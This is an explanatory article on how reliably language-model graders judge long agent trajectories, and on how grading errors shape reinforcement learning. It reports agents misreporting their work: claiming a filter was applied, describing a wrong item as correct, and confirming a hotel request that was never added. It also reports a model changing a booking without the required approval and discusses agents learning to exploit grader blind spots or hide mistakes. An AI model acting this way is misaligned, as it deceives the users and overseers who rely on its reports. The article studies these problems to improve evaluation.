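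The best grader, GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the recording, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 80.9% on the hard part of the benchmark. On the easier part, it scored 92.6%, and Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model, scored 96.0% without tools. The team defined the hard part as the cases on which three other models often erred, so a large gap was expected. The results on the easier part suggest that graders can accurately judge recordings of this length when the mistake is fairly obvious.

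### How far accuracy falls with length

Plan-RewardBench also reports that graders' accuracy is fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but drops sharply above 32,000, where several graders do worse than chance. The drop is steepest for language models that read both trajectories together. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably because reading both doubles the amount of text.

The end of that curve is based on few pairs. The team doesn't report how many pairs are in the longest bin, but its other figures limit which pairs could be there. The longest single trajectory has 29,622 tokens, so a pair can pass 32,000 only if the lengths of its two trajectories are added together. In four of the seven groups, even the two longest trajectories add up to less than that. In the two hard planning groups, both trajectories in a pair would need more than 14,000 tokens, while the averages are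 about 4,300 and 6,500. In the group on recovery from tool errors, the worse trajectory would need about 14,800 tokens, more than three times the average.

The bin may therefore hold only a handful of pairs. If it held ten, a grader with a true accuracy of 65% would get fewer than half right about one time in ten. Because all the graders judged the same pairs, a few odd or mislabelled pairs could also push several graders below chance together. The curve is reasonable evidence that very long inputs reduce accuracy, but it can't show by how much or at what length the drop begins.

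Counting turns in the conversation instead of tokens gives a different pattern:

| Turns | Language-model graders | Learned reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Language-model graders were more accurate on the longest conversations than on the shortest. The accuracy of learned reward models, which output a score with no written reasoning, fell almost to chance as length increased. But the type of task also changes with length. Requests that tools can't help with average 2.2 turns, while hard multi-turn planning averages 20.9, so neither the curve by token count nor the table by turn count isolates the effect of length.

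*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on individual steps. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as helpful, neutral or harmful, and graders tried to reproduce the labels. The graders tended to label steps as helpful too often, which lowers their accuracy more on trajectories with many mistakes. Failed attempts contain a larger share of mistakes, and in three of the four task sources they are also longer than successful ones. Graders could therefore do worse on long trajectories because of the mistakes in them rather than their length. However, these trajectories are fairly short, averaging between about 3 and 16 agent steps depending on the task and the outcome.

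Length doesn't always make grading harder. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested graders on six sets of long written answers and found that the effect of length depended on the dataset. On one, some models graded the longer answers more accurately. These were documents, not agent trajectories, but the result is a reason to consider what the extra length contains. A long report on one subject may give a grader more information to judge by, while a long trajectory often adds searches, screens and changes of plan that the grader has to connect.

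### Why long trajectories are hard to grade

The decisive evidence may be one detail among hundreds. In a 115-step recording from *AgentHorizon*, the person is told to include a triangular accent in a logo. They draw a pentagon, then recolour and export the logo as instructed. Every step after the wrong shape looks like progress, so the grader has to compare that shape with the original request. In another recording, of 195 steps, the person completes the work but also publishes changelog text that nobody asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted it. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses the term "argument blindness" for a similar error, in which a grader misses a wrong value in a tool call. On the Myrtle Beach trip, the wrong value might be the dates in a hotel search, after which the agent carefully compares rooms that the traveller can't use.

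Sometimes the grader doesn't receive the evidence it needs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter grader received only the user's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the grader's input was the same for a faulty run as for the clean run it was made from, and it couldn't tell them apart. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs of these types, and flagged the clean runs equally often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 clean runs. The support desk is a simple, fixed environment, so checking every step would probably work less well elsewhere.

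The same experiment shows why researchers need to test graders on successful attempts as well as failed ones. A grader that rejects 76% of failed attempts is useless if it also rejects 76% of successful ones.

A grader can have the whole record and still rely too heavily on the last screen. One task in MobileJudgeBench was to create a subfolder in the DCIM folder, where Android phones keep photos. The agent created it and then moved to another screen. Graders rejected the attempt because the final screenshot showed a different location. This kind of mistake explained 12 of the 48 trajectories that GPT-5-mini misjudged under most methods, but only one of the 78 that Qwen misjudged.

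The last screen can also make a failure look like a success. In another phone task, the agent had to find the cheapest one-way flight from Hong Kong to London on 31 August. It reached a results page with the right cities and date but never identified the cheapest flight, and graders still accepted its work. Similar mistakes, in which the screen only resembled a correct result, made up 8 of GPT-5-mini's 48 cases and 17 of Qwen's 78. The final screen shows a smaller share of the work in a long task, so graders that rely on it leave more unchecked.

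The agent's own account can mislead a grader in the same way. In one *AgentRewardBench* example, a user wanted a search filter that included a particular ID. After several failed attempts, the agent stated in its reasoning that it had applied the filter, and the grader repeated this claim and accepted the attempt. In another, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but described it as the correct one, and the grader accepted the description. Graders may rely more on an agent's summary in place of the record when the record is long. Graders that get the agent's reasoning but few or no screenshots also have less evidence to check it against.

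Long tasks give the user more time to change the request. Wang and colleagues found that weaker graders often prefer a trajectory that competently carries out the original plan to one that follows the new instruction. Suppose the traveller sets a budget of $1,400 but lowers it to $1,200 after seeing the first flights. A $1,350 plan is now over budget, although it would have met the original limit. To reject it, the grader has to detect the change and apply it to everything afterwards, while still applying the constraints that didn't change.

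Graders also miss constraints that never change. On MobileJudgeBench, one instruction was to find the nearest parking lot, and graders accepted an attempt that opened an arbitrary one from the search results. Missed constraints like this explained 27 of Qwen's 78 cases. Another 27 were partly finished tasks that graders accepted as complete, such as a note with the right text that the agent hadn't saved. Longer tasks tend to have more parts, so graders have more chances to make both mistakes.

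Wang and colleagues report that graders often fail to penalise a final violation after many helpful turns. One pair of trajectories in Plan-RewardBench begins with a long, harmless conversation about running a hospital's IT systems. The user then asks for a script to switch off a badge check on the hospital's kiosks without formal approval. The agent refuses in the better trajectory and suggests requesting an emergency exception, but supplies the script in the worse one. A grader that forms an overall impression will give this last reply little weight, even though it should decide the outcome.

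Tool errors create a similar problem because a retry can look like a recovery. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the agent must draw a rectangle and return the picture. In the better trajectory, a tool rejects the agent's colour setting, and the agent reads the error message, adds the missing transparency value and succeeds. In the worse one, the agent fixes an error in the drawing command, but the picture then arrives without its image data. The agent repeats the same request and gets the same result. According to Wang and colleagues, graders tend to give credit for a retry even if the request is unchanged. To tell a useful retry from a futile one, a grader must compare the two calls and work out from the error message whether the change could help.

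The last pattern is "effort bias", the same team's term for graders giving credit for needless tool calls. One user in the benchmark asks whether storms are approaching Tampa Bay, but the agent's only tools search a wallpaper website. The agent should admit that it can't check the weather and suggest another source. Searching for wallpapers wouldn't help, yet graders often prefer trajectories with unnecessary calls over direct answers. The best grader chose correctly on only 75.55% of the pairs in this group.

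Effort bias isn't caused by length, because these pairs are the shortest in the benchmark. But a longer trajectory contains more visible effort that can sway the grader. *BabelJudge* describes a related preference for the longer of two trajectories, and a way to measure it. Researchers add useless steps to a good trajectory and count how often the grader prefers the padded version. This separates a preference for length from a preference for useful extra work, which an ordinary comparison of long and short attempts can't do.

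It is hard to say which of these problems matters most. The phone study counts the causes of grading errors, but only for trajectories that most methods got wrong. Wang and colleagues read the graders' mistakes and describe outdated constraints, late violations, futile retries and effort bias, but they don't report how often each occurs.

### How small errors add up

Even a grader that is good at checking individual steps may do badly on a whole trajectory. Suppose the right verdict depends on n separate checks, and the grader gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the probability that every check is right is

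P(all correct) = p^n

If a grader makes 50 independent checks, each with 98% accuracy, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The table includes 121 checks because that is the median number of steps in an *AgentHorizon* recording.

| Accuracy of each check | 10 checks all correct | 50 checks all correct | 121 checks all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.2% |
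| 98% | 82% | 36% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 30% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

The grader would need about 99.8% accuracy on each check to get all 50 right in 90% of trajectories. Current graders appear to be well below that. In *AgentProcessBench*, three strong models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. Part of the gap reflects ambiguity, because the labels include a neutral category that is hard to separate from the others, and two people working independently agreed on 89.1% of steps.

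Yet graders reached more than 90% on the easier *AgentHorizon* cases, far above what we would expect from the table for 121 steps. The calculation can't be a literal model of grading, partly because it assumes that errors are independent, when they tend to cluster. For example, a grader that misreads the travel dates may then misjudge the flights, the hotel and the total cost. When errors cluster, more trajectories are graded without any errors. In the extreme case, where the 50 checks are always either all right or all wrong, the grader gets all of them right 98% of the time.

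The steps of a trajectory also depend on one another, which *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives as a reason computer-use trajectories are particularly hard to evaluate. In Fan and colleagues' labels, once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake or starts an unrelated part of the task. A grader that misses the first mistake can therefore mislabel a series of steps. Finding the first mistake is also harder than labelling a single step, because the grader must avoid false alarms on all the earlier ones.

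Many checks don't affect the verdict, either. A grader can misjudge a pointless museum search and still be right about whether the itinerary succeeds. Other checks matter a great deal and are much harder than average, so one of them, such as noticing the pentagon, can decide the verdict almost by itself.

How a grader combines its checks determines which errors become more common as trajectories get longer. If it rejects an attempt whenever any check appears to fail, then with 50 independent checks and a 2% false-alarm rate for each, it would reject 64% of good trajectories but seldom accept a bad one. A grader that overlooks isolated problems would avoid most of those false alarms, but it would also accept the logo with the pentagon, where a single isolated problem makes the attempt a failure. On the hard part of *AgentHorizon*, without tools, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 93.8% of successes and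 rejected only 61.5% of failures, while GPT-5.5 accepted 56.4% of successes and rejected 80.7% of failures.

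## Giving the grader better evidence

When an agent's transcript says "your request has been added", a grader can't verify the claim unless the tool results show that the request was added. Developers have tried giving the grader tools to check the outcome, training the agent to submit proof, having the grader read each attempt several times, and using a program to check what it can so that the grader judges only the rest.

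### Graders that use tools

Some tools only help a grader navigate a long record. On the hard part of AgentHorizon, tools for inspecting the recording raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by about 12 points.

Other tools let a grader collect evidence that the record doesn't contain. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks. The tasks involve searching the web, changing files and databases, or editing PowerPoint, Word and Excel documents. For everything except web search, the team replays the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment to recreate the state the agent left it in. The grader can then open the folder, query the database or inspect the document before giving a verdict.

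For search tasks, the grader has a browser. In one example, an agent gave 9 August 2025 as the release date of the latest version of a technical report. A grader without tools couldn't confirm the date. A grader with a browser opened the report's page, found that the date was 19 September, and rejected the answer.

The team used F1 as its measure. It combines precision with recall, the share of real successes that the grader accepts:

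F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the two models that the team tested both ways on every group of tasks.

| Task group | GPT-5-mini, reading only | GPT-5-mini, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, reading only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
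| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised the averages for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek by about 13 points. But the averages count each group equally, even though the three document groups, where GPT-5-mini gained most, hold only 104 of the 516 trajectories. When the groups are weighted by their number of trajectories, GPT-5-mini's gain is between 9 and 10 points and DeepSeek's is about 14.

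The F1 scores also look better than they are. If half the attempts are successes, a grader that accepts everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. GPT-5-mini scored below that on average without tools and only about five points above it with them. (Shi and colleagues describe only the file and database trajectories as balanced between successes and failures, so 67% is a rough guide for the others.)

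A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 by reading alone, which was higher than GPT-5-mini with tools and about two points below DeepSeek with tools. For budget reasons, the team didn't run Gemini 3 Pro with tools on the whole benchmark, so it is unclear how much tools would help the best graders.

Giving the grader more turns to use its tools helped in the four task groups that the team tested, with most of the gain coming in the first few turns. More reasoning helped less, with GPT-5-mini scoring 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. More evidence could lower the score. On Word tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 76.9 when it could take screenshots and 72.2 when it could read a text outline of the screen, but 54.5 when it could do both. There are only 24 Word trajectories, so a few verdicts could account for much of that drop, but Gemini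 3 Flash showed the same pattern.

This approach needs an environment that developers can restore. Shi and colleagues left out shopping and travel searches because prices and links change too quickly. With TravelPlanner's stored database, a grader could repeat the search for a $180 flight to Myrtle Beach and get the same result. On a live airline site, the fare might have risen since the agent found it, and the grader would reject a plan that had reported the fare accurately. A grader that probes the live environment, such as ProRe, has to do so before the next attempt changes it.

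Graders can also use tools for calculation. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a grader, TIR-Judge, to write and run Python code, read the output, and repeat until it is ready to give a verdict. When grading a travel plan, for example, it could add up the prices in code instead of estimating the total in prose.

TIR-Judge is trained by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples where the better answer is known from human labels or an automatic check. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 if it is in the right format and the grader ran code at most three times, without errors. A correct verdict that breaks any of these conditions earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns 0. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, running any code counts as a format error, so the grader also learns when code is unlikely to help.

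Across seven benchmarks, TIR-Judge beat strong graders that reason only in text by up to 6.4% in pointwise grading and up to 7.7% in pairwise grading. The version with 8 billion parameters reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's performance at picking the best answer from a list. But these benchmarks contain answers to single prompts, and three runs of code would be too few for a trajectory with dozens of facts to check. Code can also confirm that fares were added up correctly, but not that the fares are real.

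### Agents that collect their own proof

An agent can identify the important steps in its record, and it still has access to the environment when it finishes. *SmartSnap* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, uses both advantages. After completing a task, the agent reviews what it did and submits the numbers of the steps that prove the result. Software then extracts each of those actions and the response that followed it.

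The agent chooses the evidence but can't write it. This guards against mistakes like the one where a grader believed an agent's false claim that it had applied a search filter. If the record contains no good proof, the agent can take extra steps to produce it. For example, when an agent installs a browser extension, the confirmation box closes, but that doesn't show that the extension has loaded. The agent can look for the extension's icon in the toolbar and submit that screen.

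The grader receives the instruction, the agent's final message and the selected steps. It must treat anything that the evidence doesn't show as not having happened. The reward has four parts:

R = R_format + R_validity + R_complete + R_concise

R_complete is 1 if the evidence proves that the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. R_validity is a smaller reward, such as 0.5, for evidence relevant to the task, even if it proves failure. Irrelevant evidence brings a penalty. R_format penalises formatting errors, and R_concise subtracts a small amount for each piece of evidence.

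A failed attempt with relevant evidence therefore scores higher than one with irrelevant evidence, so GRPO can learn from a group with no successes. The drawback is that when every attempt in a group succeeds with valid evidence, the rewards differ only because the agents submitted different numbers of steps, and GRPO turns even that tiny difference into full-sized advantages.

The team trained agents on phone tasks from AndroidLab, a benchmark with 138 tasks in nine apps. The agents read a text description of each screen instead of a screenshot. Compared with the same kinds of model given only instructions, success rates improved by up to 26.08% for a model with 8 billion parameters and up to 16.66% for one with 30 billion. These gains include the effect of fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. They show that agents can learn from this kind of grading, but they don't measure how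 much more accurate the grader became.

The rule about missing evidence also makes it easier for an agent to hide a mistake. An agent that booked the wrong room and then the right one could submit only the second booking, and the grader would assume the first never happened. A program that listed every booking and payment in the full record would reveal the first booking and take very little compute.

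### Several readings of the same attempt

A grader can accept a failed attempt on one reading and reject it on the next. *ZeroGUI* (2025), a method for training agents to operate computer screens without human labels, therefore has a model that can read images review all the screenshots of an attempt several times. The attempt counts as a success only if the model accepts it every time.

Suppose one reading accepts a failed attempt with probability a and a successful attempt with probability s. If the readings err independently, all n readings accept the failed attempt with probability a^n and the successful one with probability s^n. Both shrink as n grows, so a grader that requires every reading to accept will accept fewer failures but also reject more successes.

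The table starts from a grader that accepts 15% of failures and rejects 4% of successes, like the best one in MobileJudgeBench. The last two columns assume that two-thirds of its mistakes are shared, meaning the grader would repeat them on every reading.

| Readings that must all accept | Failures accepted, independent errors | Successes rejected, independent errors | Failures accepted, mostly shared errors | Successes rejected, mostly shared errors |
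|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 4% | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 11.5% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 18.5% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Requiring three readings to all accept an attempt almost eliminates false positives if their errors are independent. If 30% of the agent's attempts succeed, precision rises from 73% to 99%. If the errors are mostly shared, precision rises only to 80%, and a fourth and fifth reading would reject more good attempts without catching any more bad ones. With three readings and independent errors, a majority vote would reject only 0.5% of successes but accept 6.1% of failures. Requiring unanimity makes sense if rewarding a failure does more harm than missing a success.

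Repeated readings are likely to share errors because they all use the same model and the same evidence. Repetition removes the mistakes the grader makes by chance. It can't help when evidence is missing, as in Mohammadi's experiment, where the final reply was identical in the faulty and clean runs. It also won't help much if a model consistently overlooks something, such as an unsaved note.

Using different models should help more, since Qwen and GPT-5-mini tended to make opposite mistakes in MobileJudgeBench. Requiring both to accept an attempt would block most of the failures that Qwen usually accepted, but would also withhold credit from the successes that GPT-5-mini usually rejected.

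Grading a long attempt repeatedly uses many tokens. Reading eight travel-planning trajectories of average length three times each would take about 247,000 tokens, compared with 82,000 for a single reading of each. *SmartSnap* considers the cost of reviewing full trajectories in this way prohibitive. *ZeroGUI* improved one agent's success rate by 63% in relative terms and another's by 14%, but the method also generates its own training tasks and continues training during the test, so these gains don't show how much the voting contributed.

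### Checking the final state

For some tasks, a program can decide whether the agent succeeded by looking at what the agent changed. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. Although the transcript looks like a success, a program could detect the failure by checking that field.

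ThinkingBox is a test environment that catches this by comparing the database after the conversation with the state it should be in. For the quiet-room task, the request must appear on the booking, and the support ticket must be marked as solved with the correct resolution. The order in which the agent looked things up doesn't matter. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, write the verdict as a product:

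V = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_m

Each c is 1 if a check passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failed check makes V zero. The checks also detect unwanted changes, such as a duplicate ticket or a refund to the wrong customer.

The team's benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent called a tool that changes records at least once and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. Anyone relying on those signs would have accepted these attempts. A careful model grader might have noticed more, but the team didn't test one on these attempts.

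In one failed attempt, a simulated customer asked for an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and described its status, and the customer replied that this solved the problem. But company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated. The database check caught the omission, whereas a grader would have had to know the policy and notice the skipped step.

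The same verdict can serve as a reward. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 tasks outside the benchmark, using groups of eight attempts. They chose tasks that the model sometimes completed and sometimes failed before training. Training raised the model's average success rate on the benchmark from 51.70% to 60.78%. A separate run, which updated only a small set of added weights, raised the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 5.65% to 13.33%.

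Much of the improvement was in how consistently the model passed tasks it could already pass sometimes. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the number of tasks the 27-billion-parameter model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. On one task, a traveller wants to exchange a suite for a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. Afterwards, it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20. But training did not extend the range of tasks the model could do. The number it passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release.

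It is less clear how far the gains carry over to other work. PyTorchKR points out that, according to the announcement, the benchmark covers different domains from the training tasks, but according to the documentation released with the code, it covers new tasks in the same domains. The training tasks aren't public, so outsiders can't check which is right. Li and colleagues also didn't train the same model with a language-model grader. The nine-point gain therefore shows that the database check is a useful reward, but not how much better it is than a grader's verdict.

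For a check like this, the developer must know the starting records and the correct end state, and the agent must be able to change records only through the tools provided. Every attempt must also start from a clean copy so that earlier attempts can't affect its grade. Refunds, booking changes and access requests can meet these conditions, but planning a weekend for someone's elderly parents can't, because many different plans would be good. Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible outcomes and inspected every remaining task by hand, so producing suitable tasks takes a lot of work, even though running the check takes almost no effort.

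The expected result can also be wrong. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes training a model to turn questions into database queries, which a program can check by comparing each query's result with a stored answer. The company used a training set that experts had checked, because errors in the stored answers could spoil the training. Even when the stored answer is correct, a faulty query may happen to return the right rows from a particular database.

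A database check misses mistakes that don't change the database. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, nothing checks the agent's final message, so an agent could process a refund correctly but tell the customer the wrong amount and still pass. The database check would also miss an agent that looked up another guest's details without changing them.

### Combining a check with a grade

Microsoft's test for the quiet-room task covers part of this gap. After the database check, a grader judges whether the reply says that the room preference is subject to availability. A program that looked for a fixed phrase would reject good replies that worded this differently. The grader reads only one short message and looks for one fact, and it can't overrule the database check. Thirty of the 507 tasks use a grader this way.

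A developer who wants a broader assessment of the reply can use the database check as a gate for the grader's score:

r = V × s

Here s is the grader's score from 0 to 1, and V is the verdict of the database check. The table applies this to four invented attempts at the quiet-room task.

| Attempt | Database check | Grader's score | Advantage, score alone | Advantage, gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
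| Adds the request and explains that it isn't guaranteed | 1 | 0.90 | +0.85 | +1.35 |
| Adds the request but replies curtly | 1 | 0.60 | −0.72 | +0.58 |
| Warmly confirms the request but never adds it | 0 | 0.95 | +1.11 | −0.96 |
| Gives a confused reply and adds nothing | 0 | 0.50 | −1.24 | −0.96 |

With the grader's score alone, training would most strongly encourage the false confirmation and discourage the curt agent that did the work. The gate reverses both effects. The grader's mistakes can still affect which of the two successful attempts gets the larger advantage, but they can no longer make a failed booking count as a success.

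The gate, like an all-or-nothing reward, provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. Adding the two numbers instead of multiplying them would restore a signal, but that signal would come entirely from the grader. In a group of attempts like the last two in the table, the false confirmation would get the highest reward, and training would make it more likely.

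## How grading errors change what the agent learns

Better evidence reduces a grader's errors but doesn't eliminate them, and the agent is trained on those that remain. The harm depends partly on how often the grader errs, but more on whether the agent can learn to cause the errors. Misjudging one attempt in ten at random mostly slows the agent's progress, whereas the agent can learn to fail in a particular way if the grader reliably accepts that kind of failure.

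### Errors at fixed rates

Suppose a grader gives every attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attempts that it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. A successful attempt then earns TPR × 1 + (1 − TPR) × 0 = TPR on average, and a failed attempt earns FPR. The expected gap between them is

J = TPR − FPR

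J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts successes and failures at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts failures at a higher rate than successes. The most accurate grader on the phone tasks accepted 96% of successes and 15% of failures, so its J was the difference, 0.81. GRPO subtracts the same group average from every reward, which leaves this difference unchanged.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the gap affects a whole training run. They follow p, the probability that the policy fails at a given task, and derive its rate of change:

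dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether failures increase or decrease. If J is above zero, failures become rarer and eventually disappear. If J is zero, they tend neither to increase nor to decrease, and if J is below zero, they take over. As long as J is positive, grading errors change how fast failures disappear but not whether they do.

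To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code and added errors to its rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training runs have limited length, so slower learning still produced a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. J was the same in both cases, so the effect of errors depends on more than J.

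The derivation assumes that rewards have only two values, that the policy succeeds at least occasionally, and that the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. The basic model also leaves out the limit on the size of each update and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, both of which are common in training. The penalty matters because it counteracts the reward. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), when the penalty stays fixed, a weaker reward signal makes training settle at a worse point, so training for longer may not make up the difference.

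### When successes are rare

Even a grader that accepts most successes and rejects most failures can reward more failures than successes. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 50 successes and 950 failures. A grader that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures will reward 45 of the successes and 95 of the failures. Only 32% of the rewarded attempts (45 of 140) are successes.

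The agent can still learn from these rewards because J is 0.8. A success has a 90% chance of earning a reward and a failure has a 10% chance, and this difference shows up over many groups. But single groups are often misleading. With eight attempts in a group, about 34% of groups contain a real success. Another 38% contain no success but at least one failure that the grader accepts, and training then encourages that failure.

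The table shows the same grader on tasks of different difficulty. The last column uses the formula above to compare how fast an agent learns from this grader with how fast it would learn from a perfect one.

| Agent's real success rate | Rewarded attempts that really succeeded | Learning speed relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 69% | 73% |
| 5% | 32% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% | 26% |

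J is 0.8 in every row, but the useful part of the signal shrinks as false positives increase. False positives add variation to the rewards, and GRPO divides by that variation.

On hard tasks, a stricter grader can therefore be better even if its J is lower. A grader that accepts 60% of successes and 1% of failures has a J of 0.59. At a 5% success rate, by the formula, its speed is 66% of a perfect grader's, compared with 50% for the more lenient grader. At a 50% success rate, the lenient grader is faster, at 80% compared with 64%.

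Long tasks are prone to this problem because agents often fail at them, particularly early in training. Graders may also be less accurate on hard tasks, which lowers J where successes are already scarce. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which a grader without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% when stronger models wrote them. These measurements come from fixed sets of answers rather than training runs, but they show that an average J can hide tasks on which the grader gives little useful signal, and that J can fall as the agent improves.

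### Four reward sources for a phone agent

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested whether more accurate graders produce better agents. The team used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, UI-TARS-7B-SFT, on the easy tasks in AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks that a program can check. The model had eight attempts per task and at most 20 steps per attempt. The training runs differed only in the source of the rewards, which was either AndroidWorld's rule-based checker or the team's simple grading method with one of three language models.

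| Source of rewards | Agreement with human labels | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all 116 tasks | Final success rate, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The most accurate reward sources produced the best agents. However, the final test used the same rule-based checker that had rewarded the best agent, so that agent was trained on exactly what the test measures, including any mistakes in the checker. The team describes that agent's result as an upper bound. The 9.2-point lead over GPT-5-mini on easy tasks therefore overstates the benefit of more accurate rewards by an unknown amount. This problem doesn't affect comparisons among the three language models.

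The success rates are averages over three random seeds, which varied the testing but not the training. The reported computing time implies a single training run for each reward source. A second run with the same grader might have produced a noticeably different agent, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one reward source is better than another.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as graders, but 93.7% of the attempts that GPT-5.2 accepted were real successes, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's grades did better at its best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which is consistent with false positives doing more harm than false negatives. At the end of training, however, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks. The team calls the evidence suggestive.

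The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 accepted 76% of successes and 3% of failures, while Qwen accepted 94% and 14%, which gives Qwen the higher J (0.79 to 0.72). With GRPO's division by σ included, Rad and colleagues' formula predicts that the two graders produce equal learning speeds when the agent succeeds about 35% of the time. Below that rate the agent should learn faster with GPT-5.2 as the grader, and above it with Qwen. A small or inconsistent difference between the two agents is therefore roughly what the formula predicts.

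### Injected errors in mathematics

Gupta and Joshi searched for studies up to September 2026 and found none that trained agents on long tasks while measuring errors in their rewards. The phone experiment is one exception, though its tasks are fairly short. Most controlled evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and researchers can then introduce errors into its results at a known rate.

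Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Diversity*, using GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, over three training runs for each setting. J here measures only the errors the team added.

| Errors added to the rewards | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 48.4% |
| Rejects 5% of correct answers | 0.95 | 48.2% |
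| Rejects 10% of correct answers | 0.90 | 47.8% |
| Accepts 5% of wrong answers | 0.95 | 47.6% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 0.90 | 46.8% |

At a rate of 10%, false positives lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and false negatives by 0.6, although J was the same. Accuracy varied by about half a point between runs without added errors, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance. False positives also did more harm in the results on Python code. One likely reason is that the training set includes hard problems, on which wrong answers greatly outnumber correct ones.

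Some models tolerate far more noise. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. J is 0.4 at that error rate, so the errors should only have slowed its learning.

Results from Qwen models need particular caution. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, for which J is zero, and its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in its earlier training, since it could reconstruct 54.60% of them from the first 60% of their text. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Of the 46 studies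 in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the literature may overstate how well training works with bad rewards.

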